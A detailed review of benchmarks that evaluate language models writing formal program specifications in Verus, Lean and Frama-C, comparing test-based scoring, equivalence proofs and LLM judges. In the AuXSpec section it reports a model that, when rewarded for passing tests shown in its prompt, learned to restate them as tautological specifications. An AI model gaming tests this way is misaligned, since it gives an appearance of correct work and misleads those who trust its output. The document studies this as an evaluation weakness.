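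Chen and colleagues asked three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max) to propose a mix of valid and invalid inputs, then submitted the inputs to LeetCode's judge. If the judge rejected an input, they labelled it invalid. If the judge accepted it, they labelled it valid and recorded the judge's output as the correct one. They repeated this until they had 50 inputs of each kind for each problem, although some problems have fewer than 50 valid inputs in total.

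To collect wrong outputs, they asked Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini to solve each problem, ran the solutions on the valid inputs, and saved every output that differed from the judge's. This gave an average of 67.8 wrong outputs per problem. As in VeriContest, this method can mislabel a correct output as wrong when a problem has several correct answers.

The invalid inputs are a different kind from those in Verus-SpecBench. One example has the letters "a" and "b" where two numbers should be. Agarwal and colleagues would discard this as malformed, and the Verus data types would rule it out anyway. In Python, the precondition has to check that the inputs are numbers, so part of the score depends on checks that a Verus specification doesn't need.

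The instructions to the three models also forbade very large inputs. As with the truncated files in Verus-SpecBench, tests are therefore less likely to reveal a wrong upper limit on list length.

### Human errors and mutants

The benchmarks differ most in where their wrong outputs come from.

| | Verus-SpecBench | VeriContest | CodeSpecBench (functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 581 from Codeforces | 722 from LeetCode, 284 from Codeforces | 2,494 from LeetCode |
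| Valid inputs | Official tests and hacks | Verified generators | Models, with labels from LeetCode's judge |
| Invalid inputs | Rejected hacks | None | Models, with labels from LeetCode's judge |
| Wrong outputs | Contestants' programs | Altered programs and outputs | Faulty solutions by models |
| Wrong outputs per problem | Median 29 | Median 2,610 | Mean 67.8 |

A contestant's program can be wrong because the contestant misunderstood the problem or chose a method that works only most of the time. One example of the resulting errors is the rectangle of 9, 9, 15 and 15, which meets every condition except that P²/S be as small as possible. A small change to a correct program is less likely to produce this kind of error, and adding 1 to a correct answer often produces an output that even a loose postcondition rejects. VeriContest has ninety times as many wrong outputs as Verus-SpecBench (2,610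 compared with 29), but for this reason they are not ninety times as demanding.

Researchers can make mutants for any problem with a correct program, including new problems and ones that nobody has hacked. Mutants can also produce strange outputs that a human reviewer might not think to check. In VeriContest, they exposed the postcondition that accepted −9 and −8 as positions in a list.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer human hacks partly because language models in a 2025 study struggled to find inputs that break almost-correct programs. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this argument may be weaker now. Human hacks still have an advantage because Codeforces has checked each one with the problem's own validator and checker.

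### Which problems each method leaves out

Verus-SpecBench can include a problem even if nobody has proved a solution correct. But each problem needs at least five well-formed invalid inputs and five wrong outputs, which favours problems that attracted many hacks. Easier problems usually have more submissions to hack, which may help explain the median rating of 1200 in a sample meant to cover a range of difficulties.

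VeriContest requires a complete proof for every problem, which excludes many more of them. Of the 2,294 problems that failed the screening, 1,019 needed unsupported language features and 897 needed complex data structures, such as priority queues or search trees. Another 354 passed the screening but were not proved in time. The most common obstacle, in 159 cases, was proving that a greedy algorithm or dynamic programming finds the best possible answer. Both techniques build a solution step by step, and the code is often much shorter than the proof that no better solution exists.

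The losses fall mainly on hard problems. On LeetCode, the share of problems labelled "Hard" was 23.7% before screening, 16.3% after it and 8.4% in the final benchmark. On Codeforces, the share rated 1400 to 1900 fell from 48.6% to 29.2% and then to 19%. Of the 284 Codeforces problems that remain, 118 have the lowest rating, 800, and the median is no higher than 1000. A problem may be hard to prove but easy to specify, so some of the missing problems would have been good specification tasks.

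Because CodeSpecBench needs neither hacks nor proofs, and Python handles trees and priority queues easily, it keeps many kinds of problems that VeriContest excludes. However, nobody can use its specifications directly in a verifier such as Verus.

### Models that helped build the tests

gpt5.3-codex chose the data types for Verus-SpecBench and is also one of the six models that Agarwal and colleagues scored. The types it chose may suit its own way of writing specifications. For problem 1051B, where the input is a single pair of numbers, it chose a list of pairs, and every specification has to work with that list. It also affected which problems were included, because a problem could enter the benchmark only if gpt5.3-codex managed to write a working parser and printer for it. Any advantage this gave the model was not enough to put it first, since gemini-3.1pro scored higher.

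In VeriContest, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote most of the first drafts of the reference specifications. It isn't among the ten models Xie and colleagues scored, but two of those, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, come from the same company.

The three models that supplied wrong outputs for CodeSpecBench are also among those it scores, which could lower their scores. If GPT-5-mini misreads a problem, its faulty solution produces wrong outputs for the test set. If it then writes a postcondition from the same misreading, the postcondition may accept those outputs and fail. A model that misreads the problem differently may reject them and face fewer tests that expose its own mistake. GPT-5-mini nevertheless had the highest pass rate on this part of the benchmark.

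## Running a specification against test cases

To score a specification on a test case, an evaluator must check whether the specification accepts that case. A Verus specification is a formula written for a prover, so a computer cannot always evaluate it step by step, as it could by running an ordinary program.

### Conditions that a computer cannot run

In the watermelon problem, the output should be YES exactly when there are two positive even numbers a and b with a + b = w. A program that followed this condition literally would try one pair after another. For w = 7 it would never stop, because no pair works and there is always another to try. A person sees at once that a and b must both be smaller than w, but the condition doesn't include that fact.

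Conditions that begin with "for all" have the opposite problem. A program can refute a claim about all integers by finding one exception, but it can never confirm the claim by checking integers one at a time.

Verus avoids this difficulty because Z3 reasons about the formula as a whole instead of trying every value. Specifications can therefore use the type `int`, which covers all whole numbers, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Ordinary Rust has neither `int` nor quantifiers, so the Rust compiler cannot turn a formula that uses them into a program.

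### Proof first, then execution

The evaluator in Verus-SpecBench starts by looking for a proof. It copies the values of the test case into the agent's file and makes two versions of the file. One contains the claim that the specification accepts the case, and the other contains the claim that the specification rejects it. For a test of the postcondition, the two claims are:

```rust
assert(post_spec(input, output));     // the specification accepts the case
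assert(!post_spec(input, output));    // the specification rejects the case
```

One test case for the search problem pairs the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20 with the wrong output 3. If the postcondition lacks the "leftmost" condition, Verus only has to confirm that position 3 exists and holds 20 to prove that the specification accepts the case, so the specification fails the test. If the postcondition is faithful, the rejection claim is true because there is a 20 before position 3.

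The two claims cannot both be true, so a proof of either settles the case. Verus may fail to prove either one in the time allowed. An agent can make this less likely by adding proofs to its file, but these have to establish general facts about the specification, since most of the tests are hidden.

If both proofs fail, the evaluator translates the specification into Rust, compiles it and runs it on the test case. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the process with Codeforces problem 1197D. The input is an array and two numbers, m and k. The score of a stretch of consecutive elements is its sum minus k for every full or partial group of m elements, and the empty stretch scores 0. The program must print the highest score of any stretch.

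In the example, the array is 2, −4, 15, −3, 4, 8, 3, with m = 3 and k = 10. The best stretch runs from 15 to the end. Its sum is 27, and subtracting 2 × 10 for its five elements leaves a score of 7. To show that 7 is correct, Verus would have to prove that no other stretch scores higher. A program can instead calculate the scores of all 28 non-empty stretches and compare them with 7.

### Turning "for all" into a loop

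Verus has a feature called `exec_spec` that translates some specifications into Rust. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the specification requires every point in a list to have equal x and y coordinates. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```rust
forall |i: usize| 0 <= i < points.len() ==> points[i].y == points[i].x
```

The translation is a loop:

```rust
let mut result = true;
let mut i = 0;
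while i < points.len() {
    if !(points[i].y == points[i].x) {
        result = false;
        break;
    }
    i += 1;
}
result
```

The range before the arrow gives the loop its start and end. `exec_spec` therefore requires a lower and an upper bound for every variable in a quantifier. The variable must also have one of Rust's limited whole-number types, or be a single character, so `int` is not allowed. To make the watermelon condition executable, an agent has to add the bounds that the problem statement leaves out:

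```rust
exists |a: i64, b: i64| 0 < a < w && 0 < b < w
    && a % 2 == 0 && b % 2 == 0 && a + b == w
```

The search now ends after a limited number of pairs. The meaning hasn't changed, because two positive numbers that add up to w are both smaller than w.

The original `exec_spec` could not handle this condition because it allowed only one variable per quantifier. It also supported few data types beyond numbers, text and simple sequences. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to allow several variables per quantifier and to support sets, maps (which link keys to values) and multisets (in which an element can appear more than once).

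The original feature also generates a proof that the Rust code matches the formula, but Verus sometimes fails to verify this proof even when the code is correct. Agarwal and colleagues added a version that skips the proof, reasoning that the code is only for testing. Their scores therefore depend on the translator being correct. Without the proof, the code can also crash on a test, for instance when a calculation produces a number too large for its Rust type. This wouldn't be a problem in the formula, where numbers have no upper limit.

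### The six possible outcomes

Each test case ends in one of six ways.

| Outcome | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Accepted by proof | Verus proves that the specification accepts the case |
| Rejected by proof | Verus proves that the specification rejects the case |
| Accepted by execution | Both proofs fail, and the translated specification returns true |
| Rejected by execution | Both proofs fail, and the translated specification returns false |
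| Compile or syntax error | The specification contains an error or uses something that `exec_spec` does not support |
| No verdict | The translated specification crashes or exceeds its time or memory limit |

Only the first four outcomes can count as a pass, and only if the verdict matches the test's label. A specification that is faithful to the problem can therefore still fail if the evaluator can neither prove nor calculate its result on one of the tests.

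For the stronger models, proofs settle many of the tests with valid inputs, where the specification often only has to confirm that some numbers are within their limits. Postcondition tests depend much more on execution, which settles a large share of them for gemini-3.1pro and gpt5.3-codex, while proof settles a smaller share. Without this second stage, the evaluator would have had no verdict on the tests that execution settled.

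Among the three open models, compile and syntax errors are the most common outcome in several of the test sets. Some of their low scores therefore reflect trouble with Verus and `exec_spec` rather than a misreading of the problem. gpt5.3-codex has a different weakness, which is that Verus proves its specifications accept a noticeable share of the test cases they should reject. The translation into Rust cannot have caused these failures, because the evaluator never used it.

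Requiring specifications to be executable seems to make few tasks impossible. For at least 86% of the problems, one or more of the six models wrote a specification that the evaluator could handle and that passed every test. Some of the remaining problems may be impossible to express in `exec_spec`, and others may have been too hard for these models.

### Post2Exe in VeriContest

Xie and colleagues wrote a similar translator, Post2Exe, for the postconditions in VeriContest. They use it to check their reference specifications and to score the models. A model's postcondition must return true for every correct output in the tests and false for every wrong one.

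Post2Exe converts 854 of the 1,006 reference postconditions, or 85%. Most of the obstacles resemble those in `exec_spec`. Some postconditions contain quantifiers without bounds, and others refer to helper functions that Post2Exe cannot translate. Still others quantify over whole sequences, as in "there is a sequence of moves that reaches the goal". Even with bounds, such a quantifier can be slow to run, because there are more than a million ways to make 20 yes-or-no choices.

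Harder problems tend to need more of these constructs, so Post2Exe fails on them more often.

| Problems | Postconditions that Post2Exe cannot convert |
|---|---|
| LeetCode, Easy | 5.3% |
| LeetCode, Medium | 12.3% |
| LeetCode, Hard | 18.0% |
| Codeforces, rated 1300 or below | 27% |
| Codeforces, rated 1400 or above | 41% |

When Post2Exe cannot convert a model's postcondition, experts compare it with the reference by hand. This is fairer than Verus-SpecBench's rule, because a correct postcondition can pass even if it cannot be run. But experts must spend time on every such answer, and scores on the hardest problems depend on their judgement.

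Xie and colleagues' review of the 152 reference postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert gives an idea of how reliable that judgement is. Two reviewers initially agreed on 131 and disagreed on 21. After discussion, they found faults in 10 of those 21, but in only 3 of the other 131. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign that a postcondition might be faulty, and a single reviewer would not have had that warning.

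### The cost of an executable specification

Two formulas with the same meaning can take very different amounts of time to run. The search problem requires a sorted array, and there are two natural ways to write this:

```rust
// no element is larger than any later element
forall |i: usize, j: usize| 0 <= i < n && i <= j < n ==> arr[i] <= arr[j]

// no element is larger than the next one
forall |i: usize| 0 <= i < n - 1 ==> arr[i] <= arr[i + 1]
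```

The all-pairs and neighbours-only versions are equivalent because if each element is no larger than the next, it is also no larger than any element after that. With n = 200,000, the largest size allowed, checking all pairs takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, while checking neighbours takes about 200,000. At a billion comparisons per second, the first takes 20 seconds and the second a fraction of a millisecond. The loops can stop at the first pair out of order, so they run in full only when the array is sorted, as every valid input is.

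The slower version is better for proofs. The proof of the binary search compares elements that may be far apart, and the all-pairs version covers every such comparison directly. With the version that compares only neighbours, the programmer has to use induction to extend the comparison to distant elements. Agarwal and colleagues use all pairs in their verified binary search. They advise agents to write specifications that suit both the solver and execution, but here an agent has to favour one or the other, or write both versions and prove them equivalent.

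Other conditions have no simple equivalent that runs quickly. Problem 1197D allows arrays of up to 300,000 elements, which have about 45 billion non-empty stretches. A postcondition could avoid comparing them all by calculating the highest score with a fast algorithm and checking that the output matches. But the specification would then contain a second solution to the problem, and anyone checking the specification would have to check that algorithm too.

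Verus-SpecBench probably penalises slow specifications less often than these figures suggest. Its tests exclude the very large files that Codeforces truncates, so an array of 200,000 numbers is unlikely to appear. But a specification can still be slow on a short input. Suppose it defines a prime number n by saying that no number from 2 to n − 1 divides it. If a test contains a prime near 10¹⁸, looping over those numbers would take about 30 years at a billion steps per second.

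VeriContest provides some indirect evidence that specifications are slow when run as programs. When models write Rust code from the English description alone, they almost never exceed the time limit. When they also receive the reference specification, Claude Opus 4.7 exceeds the limit on 42 of the 1,006 problems and GPT-5.5 on 24. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models copy the specification's quantifiers into their code as loops instead of looking for an efficient algorithm.

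### One postcondition to read and another to run

*AuXSpec* describes a way to avoid this compromise using the proof language Lean. Each problem has a declarative postcondition, which defines a correct output as directly as possible, and an executable postcondition for running tests. A theorem establishes that the two agree for every valid input and every output.

A model writes both versions, under opposite instructions. The prompt for the declarative version includes the rule that "bounding or enumerating a quantifier to make it computable is a defect". The limits on a and b in the executable watermelon condition would therefore be a mistake in the declarative version, because the problem statement doesn't mention them. The prompt for the executable version requires a bound on every quantifier. The theorem has to show that adding these bounds doesn't change the meaning of the specification.

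One example is LeetCode problem 1955. The input is an array of 0s, 1s and 2s, and the task is to count the ways to pick elements, keeping their order, so that they form one or more 0s, then one or more 1s, then one or more 2s. The answer is this count modulo 10⁹ + 7. The declarative postcondition defines the count as the size of the set of all such selections, while the executable one goes through every subset of the positions. Each additional element doubles the number of subsets, so this would take far too long on a long array, but it works here because the tests are small. A prompt for choosing tests limits the number of candidates to about ten thousand, which allows arrays of about 13 elements if the postcondition tries every subset.

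For 35.5% of the 3,037 problems in the collection, Lean could run the declarative postcondition as written or with a little help from a model. The others needed a separate executable version and a proof that it was equivalent to the declarative one. AI agents wrote these proofs, which had a median length of 112 lines, and Lean checked them.

The attempts to prove equivalence revealed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed both the tests and a review by language models. In 19 of them, the declarative postcondition was wrong. The tests could not have caught these errors because they run only the executable version.

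One faulty postcondition was meant to read "for every i, if i is less than n, then A holds exactly when B does". Lean grouped the symbols differently and parsed it as "for every i, the statement 'if i is less than n, then A' holds exactly when B does", so the postcondition rejected every output. A human reviewer had read the formula and missed the error.

In Verus-SpecBench, the agent writes only one version, so there can be no mismatch of this kind between two versions written by the agent. Scoring also takes much less work, because nobody has to prove anything about the agent's answer. However, the agent has to write its specification with the evaluator in mind, so the formula that is most natural for a reader may not score best.

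Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether specifications should be executable. Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones published "Specifications are not (necessarily) executable" in 1989, and Norbert Fuchs published "Specifications are (preferably) executable" in 1992. Supporters of executable specifications value being able to try them out. Opponents point out that a specification that doesn't have to run can express more and need not commit to a particular algorithm.

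### Why tests must include cases to reject

Once a specification can run, the value of the result depends on the tests. Agarwal and colleagues first calculated pass@1 using only valid inputs and correct outputs, which a specification should accept. When they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs, all three closed models scored lower.

| Model | Only cases to accept | All cases | Drop, in points |
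|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 18.8 |
| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 7.6 |

Of the gpt5.3-codex specifications that accepted every case they should have accepted, about a quarter failed to reject at least one case they should have rejected, compared with about one in eighteen for gemini-3.1pro. Without the cases to reject, gemini-3.1pro would lead gpt5.3-codex by 6 points instead of 20.

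Experts make the same kind of mistake. Xie and colleagues ran postconditions on wrong outputs and found 60 faulty ones that had already passed the expert review. These were 7% of the 854 postconditions that Post2Exe could convert.

LeetCode problem 34, the one about the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, shows how such a fault can escape notice. The program returns two positions, or −1 twice if the number does not occur. In words, the original postcondition required the following:

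- If the number does not occur, both results are −1.
- If the first result is −1, the number does not occur.
- If the first result is 0 or more, it is the first position of the number.
- If the second result is 0 or more, it is the last position of the number.
- Either both results are −1 or neither is.
- If the first result is 0 or more, it is no larger than the second.

The postcondition accepts the wrong output [−9, −8] when the number is in the list, even though each condition looks reasonable and together they seem to cover every case. The first condition applies only when the number is absent. The other conditions that begin with "if" don't apply because both results are below −1. The fifth condition holds because neither result is −1.

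A program could have met this specification without ever finding a position, by returning [−9, −8] whenever the number was present and [−1, −1] otherwise. Xie and colleagues fixed the fault by requiring each result to be either −1 or at least 0. Some of their methods for altering outputs routinely produce negative positions. One reverses the sign of every number in a list, so it would turn a correct answer of [3, 4] into [−3, −4], which the original postcondition also accepts.

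### How many tests are enough

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how many failures they would have caught with fewer tests. Suppose that one of the four test sets contains T tests and that a faulty specification passes P of them. If the evaluator picks k of the tests at random, the probability that at least one of them exposes the fault is

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability of picking only tests that the specification passes.

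The median problem has 29 wrong outputs. Suppose that a postcondition wrongly accepts 3 of them, so that P = 26. With k = 5, the probability of catching the fault is

1 − C(26, 5) / C(29, 5) = 1 − 65,780 / 118,755 ≈ 0.45.

The next table adds larger samples and a fault that only one of the 29 tests exposes.

| Tests picked | 3 of 29 expose the fault | 1 of 29 exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
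| 10 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 29 | 1 | 1 |

A specification can fail in more than one test set. Agarwal and colleagues treat the samples from different sets as independent and combine the probabilities. Suppose the same specification also accepts one of the problem's 12 invalid inputs. Five tests drawn at random from that set would include that input with probability 5/12, or 0.42. The two samples miss their faults with probabilities 0.55 and 0.58, so the probability that at least one sample exposes a fault is 1 − 0.55 × 0.58, or about 0.68.

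For the specifications that had failed, the formula gives a probability of detection that comes close to its maximum within the first few dozen tests for most sets. Tests with correct outputs took longest, and for some models they kept revealing new failures up to about 50 to 75 tests. Similarly, the estimated pass@1 starts at 100% with no tests, falls steeply, and changes little after about 25 to 50 tests per set.

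Part of the steep fall comes from specifications that do not compile. They fail every test, so a single test is enough to detect them. Compile errors account for 54 of the 245 specifications that gpt5.3-codex got wrong, and they are even more common among the weaker models.

Agarwal and colleagues reasonably conclude from the flat part of the curve that their tests catch most of the failures that tests of this kind can expose, but this doesn't show that the specifications that passed are faithful. The calculation covers only specifications that failed at least one test in the full set. If none of the tests exposes a fault, P equals T and the formula gives a probability of 0 for any number of tests picked, so the curve would look the same however many such faults there were.

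Tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a postcondition gives the wrong verdict on 10% of wrong outputs, 29 independent random tests would miss the fault about 5% of the time. If it gives the wrong verdict on only 1% of them, the tests would miss it about 75% of the time. Hacks should do better than random tests, because contestants design them to expose likely mistakes. But those are mistakes people make when writing programs, and a model may make different ones when writing a specification.

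Contests have the same problem with programs. Each of the roughly 400,000 successful hacks that Hort and Moonen counted broke a program that had already passed the pretests. This shows that passing a small set of tests is a poor guarantee, even when the people who wrote the tests know the problem well. The count doesn't give the share of wrong programs that pass, since contestants choose to hack programs that look weak.

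### Faults that remain after the tests

*AuXSpec* gives a more direct estimate of how many accepted specifications are wrong. The researchers trained two models to write specifications and took 50 from each that had passed a handful of tests per problem and a check by language models. Two expert reviewers compared these 100 specifications with the problem statements and found errors in 10.

All ten errors were in the precondition, which accepted inputs that the problem rules out. Three specifications omitted a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits, three omitted limits on values or permitted characters, three omitted a rule about the structure of the input, and one omitted a time format.

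Proving the two postconditions equivalent would not have helped much, because neither contains the missing rule. The researchers attempted this proof for 501 accepted answers from the same two models and succeeded for 497.

A pass means little unless the tests are hidden from the model. In *AuXSpec*, the model sees the test cases in its prompt. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for passing these tests, without the additional check by language models, and it learned to restate the test cases as its specification. By the end of training, 58.8% of its answers were what the researchers call tautological, meaning that they restated an answer instead of defining what makes it correct.

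On the VERINA benchmark, this model scored 88.4% when the prompt included test cases and 52.0% when it didn't. Verus-SpecBench largely prevents this tactic by hiding almost all of its tests from the agent.

More tests of the same kind might not have caught the ten faulty preconditions. Before the review, the researchers had compared each answer with the reference specification on random inputs, but these missed the errors because they rarely reach the limit that a precondition has left out. The rejected hacks in Verus-SpecBench are better for finding such omissions, but only if a contestant once submitted an input that broke the missing rule.

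## Other ways of judging a specification

Testing misses any fault that affects none of the test cases. If experts have already written a correct specification for a problem, an evaluator can instead try to prove that a model's specification is equivalent to theirs, and such a proof can cover every input.

### Proving equivalence to a reference specification

P and Q are the precondition and postcondition of the reference specification, and P′ and Q′ are those of the model's specification. Equivalence means that four implications hold for every input x and output y.

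| Implication | What it proves |
|---|---|
| P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | The model's precondition is complete |
| P′(x) ⇒ P(x) | The model's precondition is sound |
| P(x) and Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | The model's postcondition is complete |
| P(x) and Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | The model's postcondition is sound |

The last two include P(x) so that the postconditions need to agree only on valid inputs. In the search problem, the reference requires that no element before the answer equals k. A model might instead require every element before the answer to be smaller than k. The two conditions are equivalent on a sorted array. On the unsorted array 30, 20 with k = 20 and output 1, the reference accepts and the model's version rejects, but the problem allows only sorted arrays.

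Ye and colleagues check these implications in VERINA. A theorem-proving model first looks for a proof in Lean. If it doesn't find one, the evaluator inserts the values from the benchmark's test cases into the implication. Lean can often decide the result on its own, and when it can't, a tool tries many values for the remaining variables in search of a counterexample. The evaluator also goes through the same steps for the negation of the implication. There are four possible verdicts:

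- "holds", if there is a proof;
- "does not hold", if there is a counterexample;
- "might hold", if every test passes but there is no proof;
- "unknown", if the tools cannot evaluate the implication on some of the tests.

One task is to remove the element at index k from an array. If a model's precondition is k < size + 1, it accepts k = 5 for an array of five elements, whose last index is 4. One of the tests has these values, so the verdict on soundness is "does not hold".

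Ye and colleagues show "unknown" verdicts as error bars, which run from the score if all of them are failures to the score if all are passes. "Might hold" verdicts don't widen the bars, so they evidently count as passes. The median task has only 5 tests with correct outputs and 12 with invalid inputs or wrong outputs, so these passes rest on much weaker evidence than a proof. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original experiments, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of tasks.

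Ye and colleagues also describe CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in 2025. Its 161 problems come from HumanEval, and each has a reference specification written by hand. Unlike VERINA, it has no task in which a model writes the specification, the code and the proof from the description alone.

Xie and colleagues use equivalence proofs only for the preconditions in VeriContest. To compare two preconditions, GPT-5.5 writes proofs that each implies the other, and Verus checks the proofs. If Verus rejects a proof, the model can try to repair it up to five times. If the repairs fail, human experts compare the two preconditions.

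The human step is necessary because a failed proof doesn't show that two preconditions differ. Suppose the reference requires a sorted array by comparing all pairs of elements, and the model's version compares only neighbours. The two are equivalent, but Verus will reject the proof if GPT-5.5 leaves out the induction it needs. Verus will also reject the proof if the model wrongly requires strictly increasing elements. To show that this second version differs from the reference, someone has to find a counterexample, such as the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

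Experts seem to be good at judging preconditions. When Xie and colleagues reviewed their 1,006 reference preconditions, two reviewers agreed on 993. All 13 disputed preconditions needed correction, and the review found only one other fault.

Xie and colleagues decided that language models could not yet reliably prove postconditions equivalent, so they run the postconditions on tests instead. That may soon change. In *AuXSpec*, agents proved equivalence for nearly all the trained models' accepted pairs of postconditions. However, the same model had written both postconditions in each pair and was trying to make them match. A reference and an independent answer may describe the same outputs in very different ways, which makes equivalence harder to prove.

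Proving a specification equivalent to the reference shows that it is correct only if the reference is correct. Before it was corrected, the reference for the burger problem allowed an empty list even when a solution existed. A model that correctly ruled this out would have failed an equivalence check.

### Checking whether known code verifies

Some researchers check whether a known-correct program verifies against the model's specification, which avoids the need for a reference specification. Vacuous specifications, such as those with an always-true postcondition or an always-false precondition, pass this check easily.

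*Spec-Harness* (2026), which Misu, Ma and Lopes first published as *VeriAct*, measures how often verified specifications for Java programs are informative. Its test harness uses proofs to check the precondition and the postcondition separately for correctness and completeness. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications scored at least 0.75 for both correctness and completeness of the postcondition. Houdini, a tool that doesn't use a language model, had the highest verification rate, mostly because it produced preconditions that admit no valid input. When coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code received the harness's results as feedback, their specifications captured more of the intended behaviour on tests the agents had not seen.

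Good specifications can also fail the check. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 problems from CodeContests, a public collection of contest problems with correct and incorrect solutions. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the specifications with thinking mode off, and Frama-C, a verifier for C, checked the programs against them.

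For the 500 correct programs, Wang and colleagues gave the models the code alone, the problem statement with the code, or the statement with only the function's signature, which gives the types of its inputs and output. The table shows the share of specifications that verified, with results from all three models combined.

| Program | Code only | Statement and code | Statement and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
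| No branches or loops | 61.1% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Branches but no loops | 61.6% | 54.2% | 31.6% |
| Loops, but none nested | 17.6% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
| Nested loops | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| All | 22.7% | 18.5% | 9.3% |

Most of the decline in the lower rows reflects the difficulty of proofs. The models had to write loop invariants along with the specification, which they could hardly do for loops they had not seen. Even a faithful precondition and postcondition would count as a failure if an invariant was missing.

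More surprisingly, the models did worse when they saw the problem statement as well as the code. One problem helps to explain this. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous rhombus. The program must return the number of cells in a rhombus of order n, and the solution just returns 2n(n − 1) + 1.

When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C verified the program immediately. When it also saw the statement, it defined the number of cells step by step, as the statement does:

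r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2.

Frama-C then had to prove that r(n) equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. This is easy by induction. If the formula is right for n − 1, then

r(n) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1.

Frama-C couldn't find the induction automatically, so the specification that took its definition from the problem failed to verify. It was still the better of the two, because it checked the code independently. A specification that copied its formula from the program would have verified even if the formula were wrong. The specification that did verify also allowed n = 0, although the smallest rhombus has order 1.

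### What happens when the code is wrong

The other 903 programs are wrong answers that people submitted to contests. Wang and colleagues gave the models each one along with its problem statement, without telling them that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail.

| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Wrong programs verified (of 903) | Wrong programs given a specification classed as faithful |
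|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 235 (26.0%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 222 (24.6%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 219 (24.3%) |

More wrong programs than correct ones verified against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, although there were more wrong programs to start with. Wang and colleagues concluded that the specification had followed the program's mistake in 111 of the 185 cases in which a wrong program verified. In the other 74, the specification was too weak to expose the mistake.

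A failed verification wasn't good evidence of a faithful specification either. Verification against GPT-5.5's specifications failed for 694 wrong programs, but Wang and colleagues classed only 235 of those specifications as faithful. They classed another 156 as wrong. They could not classify the remaining 303, often because they were too complex for the tools, so some of those may also be faithful.

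The classification is rough. Wang and colleagues ran each program on up to 40 tests and used a tool to check whether it violated the specification. To count as faithful, a specification had to fail verification and be violated in more than 40% of the runs in which the program gave a wrong answer. Violations on correct answers didn't count against a specification, so even a postcondition that is always false could qualify. On a sample of 150 specifications, the automatic labels agreed moderately with human judgement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57 depending on the model, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding that about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification is therefore quite uncertain.

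Wang and colleagues also tried a more elaborate procedure, in which the model first worked out the expected behaviour from the statement alone, then wrote a specification and revised it in response to Frama-C's messages. The success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs, and from 25.0% to 29.5% on wrong ones. But on wrong programs, GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and got worse with further ones. When a program is wrong, verification may fail because the specification is right, and a model that keeps revising until the program verifies can make a correct specification wrong.

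### A language model as judge

An evaluator could also ask a language model whether a specification matches the problem statement, without a reference, program or proof. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with gpt5.3-codex, which judged its own specifications for Verus-SpecBench. Its input was the problem statement, the specification and a few official tests. The comparison covers the 527 specifications that compiled.

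| | Passed all the tests | Failed at least one test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 | 359 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The judge and the tests disagreed on 75 specifications, although their overall acceptance rates were close, at 68% for the judge and 64% for the tests. The judge accepted 49 specifications that the tests rejected and rejected 26 that the tests accepted, so the disagreements partly cancelled out in the totals. A judge like this could estimate a model's overall score fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular specification is safe to use.

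If the test labels are right, the 49 acceptances are clear mistakes, because each of these specifications gives the wrong verdict on at least one test case. They make up 26% of the specifications that failed the tests. The 26 rejections are harder to interpret, because each could be a false alarm or could reflect a real fault that the tests missed.

The task was probably harder because the model was judging its own work. If it misread a problem when writing the specification, it could easily repeat the mistake when judging. A different model might catch more of these errors, though two models can also misread a problem in the same way.

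Liu and colleagues give the judge a narrower task in their tool Monty. One model describes the formal condition in English without seeing the original sentence, and another compares the description with the original clause by clause. The judge gives a score of up to 1, and Monty discards candidates whose average over several rounds is below 0.6.

In the example about inserting an element into a Java list, one candidate required the index to be less than the list's size before the insertion. This leaves out insertion at the end, and the judge gave this candidate 0.525. Another candidate could crash if the inserted element was `null`, but it received a perfect 1.0 because its English description matched the original sentence, and neither mentioned `null`. A candidate with a stray bracket, which would not compile, also scored 1.0.

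Monty therefore also compiles each candidate and tests it on the Java code with automatically generated inputs. With the fairly small model Qwen2.5-Coder, 75% of the returned translations in one dataset were right without this procedure and 91.6% with it. In a second dataset, the share rose from 64% to 85%. The translations were single sentences about one method, so a judge had much less to compare than it would with a whole contest problem.

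### Catching bugs

Earlier research often judged specifications by the bugs they caught. In nl2postcond (2023), Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions from descriptions of functions, then checked whether the postconditions rejected faulty programs. The postconditions caught one in eight Defects4J bugs. Lahiri says that Daikon, a classic tool for detecting program invariants, had missed some of these bugs.

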